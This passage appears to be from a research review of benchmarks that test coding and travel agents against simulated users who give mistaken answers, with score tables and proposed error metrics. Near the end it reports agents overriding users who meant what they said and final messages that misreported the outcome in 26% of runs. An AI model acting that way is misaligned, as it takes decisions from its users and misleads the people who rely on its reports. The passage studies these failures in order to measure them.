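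*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated users on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant; the code changed in 13,530 of them. It classifies how each user opened the conversation by whether they described the problem clearly and whether they suggested a cause. For example, if a program exports dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice, a user who is wrong about the cause might insist that the time zone is fine and blame the template.

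| How the user opened | Share of the 13,530 sessions |
|---|---|
| Clear problem, no suggested cause | 53.0% |
| Vague problem, no suggested cause | 22.9% |
| Clear problem, correct cause | 19.0% |
| Vague problem, correct cause | 0.9% |
| Wrong cause, dropped after a reasoned objection | 1.1% |
| Wrong cause, held until there was hard evidence | 1.7% |
| Other | 1.3% |

A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked ten sessions in each category by hand. The 1.7% is the share of users who opened with a wrong diagnosis and stuck to it, not an error rate for answers to questions. Programmers describing a bug may also be more careful than people booking travel.

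In the benchmark, the simulated user changes style from turn to turn, as the real users did. Automatic tests check the code after each turn, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On a task with one bug, the agent has five turns. It scores 1 for fixing the bug on the first turn, 0.8 on the second, and so on down to 0.2 on the fifth, or 0 if it never fixes the bug. A turn in which the agent only talks counts as half a turn, so asking a question lowers the score less than a failed repair does.

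Four agents did 50 tasks twice, once with these changing users and once with a user who was always clear and correct.

| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three of the four did worse with changing users. This is little evidence of how agents handle users who insist on a wrong cause, because most of the changes are between clear and vague descriptions or in whether the user suggests a cause at all. At the rate in the real sessions, only about one of the benchmark's 72 tasks would open with such a user. Wu and colleagues do at least model a persistent error, which the agent can correct by running a test or reproducing the bug.

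### Simulated users and real people

People often correct agents in real conversations. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users in almost 18,000 coding sessions objected to or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns, while agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found explicit corrections in 39% of the longer sessions in a collection of 16,000. A quarter of that collection came from *SWE-chat*, so the two findings aren't independent.

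Neither figure measures how often the user was wrong. Agents do make mistakes, and many of the corrections must have been justified, so a benchmark full of mistaken users would reward agents for resisting corrections they should accept. The users in Baumann and colleagues' data chose to record their sessions publicly, so they may be more experienced or demanding than most.

Lv and colleagues used their findings to create a 138-task benchmark with built-in contradictions. They also trained models on 6,300 simulated conversations. One model's overall score on the benchmark rose by 4% and another's by 16%. This score averages efficiency, tool use, task completion and response quality, so the improvement may have had little to do with the contradictions.

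Simulated users differ from people in ways that could make an agent look better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues cite two studies of this from 2026. Zhou and co-authors replaced the simulated users in an existing benchmark with 451 people and found that the simulated users had been wordier, more polite and more complete in their first messages. Seshadri and co-authors found that tests with simulated users could give an inaccurate picture of how well agents served speakers of some dialects. An agent that has dealt only with polite, thorough users may be poorly prepared for terse replies, such as "sunday" typed on a phone.

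Simulated users also don't rate results as people do. Li and colleagues had two people judge 990 outputs on a five-point scale. Each person matched the simulated user's rating only about 37% of the time, but came within one point of it nearly 80% of the time.

Tests can also contain errors that the tester didn't plan. The simulated replies in *AppWorld-UL* were nearly all correct, but 9% of the answers in Li and colleagues' test conflicted with the task. A tester who wants a 5% error rate therefore has to check the simulated user's actual replies, because the instructions in its script don't guarantee that rate.

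The shopping experiments by Zou and colleagues suggest a way to test agents with people. The researchers could identify wrong answers by checking them against the product descriptions, so they didn't have to invent any. The same approach could work with a current agent if the tester gave participants a travel brief that included the date of a wedding. Some participants would misread the brief or the agent's questions, and the tester could see what the agent did next. Participants would probably make more mistakes than real users and notice fewer of them, because people care less about a fictional wedding than a real one.

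### Telling good judgment from luck

Suppose an agent books Friday in 90% of the cases where the user said "Sunday" by mistake, but also in 88% of the cases where she meant Sunday. The 90% figure alone doesn't show that the agent can detect her mistakes, because it may be following the calendar and ignoring her answer.

Matched pairs of cases, in which the request, the calendar and the answer are identical but one piece of evidence differs, can reveal this. For example, her inbox might contain a hotel booking for Friday and Saturday nights in one case, and a message telling her sister that she won't be at the ceremony in the other. An agent that weighs the evidence should treat the two cases differently. The tester should also run each case several times, because a language model's output varies from run to run. If an agent overrides her answer in five runs out of ten on the same evidence,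 its successes are due in large part to chance.

In another kind of pair, the agent sees the same information in both cases and only the hidden goal differs. An agent that guesses the same way each time will get at least one case wrong, so the only reliable way to succeed is to ask a better question, or to hold off if nobody can reply. A tester who checks only the booking would give a lucky guess the same credit as carefully reading the details back to confirm them.

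Most of the benchmarks described here lack such pairs. Li and colleagues' forced-question experiment comes closest because it kept the task the same, but it varied whether the agent asked, not whether the answer was right.

### What a tester should report

An overall success rate doesn't show how often an agent makes each of the two errors that matter most. Wrongful compliance is following a mistaken answer without giving the user a fair chance to correct it, and wrongful override is acting against an answer the user meant. Suppose three agents each receive 1,000 answers, 50 of them mistaken. The last column uses the losses from the wedding example: 100 for a missed ceremony, 20 for an unwanted ticket and 1 for each question.

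| Agent | Wrongful compliance | Wrongful override | Extra questions | Right outcomes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the answer | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 0 | 95.0% | 5,000 |
| Overrides readily, never asks | 10 of 50 (20%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 0 | 95.2% | 1,760 |
| Asks when in doubt | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 150 | 98.0% | 1,750 |

The first two agents have almost the same success rate, although one never questions an answer and the other often acts against its user. The last two have almost the same total loss, but the second overrode 38 decisions by people who had meant what they said. Anyone who thinks this is wrong in itself, and not only because it wastes tickets, needs the number of these overrides reported separately.

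The tester should count extra questions that followed a mistaken answer separately from those that followed a correct one, and measure the share of mistakes that each question corrected. The tester should also report separate results for slips, misreadings, false beliefs, real changes of mind and persistent errors.

Some failures don't show up in the final outcome. An agent may take an irreversible step before it has resolved the conflict and happen to be right. It may override a user who was available to answer, which the developers' written rules discourage even when the guess turns out well. Or it may not tell the user what it did. Li and colleagues found that agents' final messages misreported the outcome in 26% of the action runs that scored below the original wording, so a tester should compare what the agent told the user with what it did.

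If the user confirms "Sunday" after seeing both dates, the agent should get credit for following her answer, even if she wanted to be at the ceremony according to the script. Otherwise agents would learn from the test to overrule informed decisions. The tester can still record the missed ceremony as a bad outcome.

Testers need many cases to estimate any of these rates precisely. Estimating a 10% rate of wrongful compliance to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 mistaken answers. If only 1.7% of conversations contained one, the tester would need over 22,000 conversations to collect them. Creating mistaken answers deliberately takes far fewer conversations. The tester can then measure each kind of error separately and recalculate the totals using the share of mistakes found in a real service.
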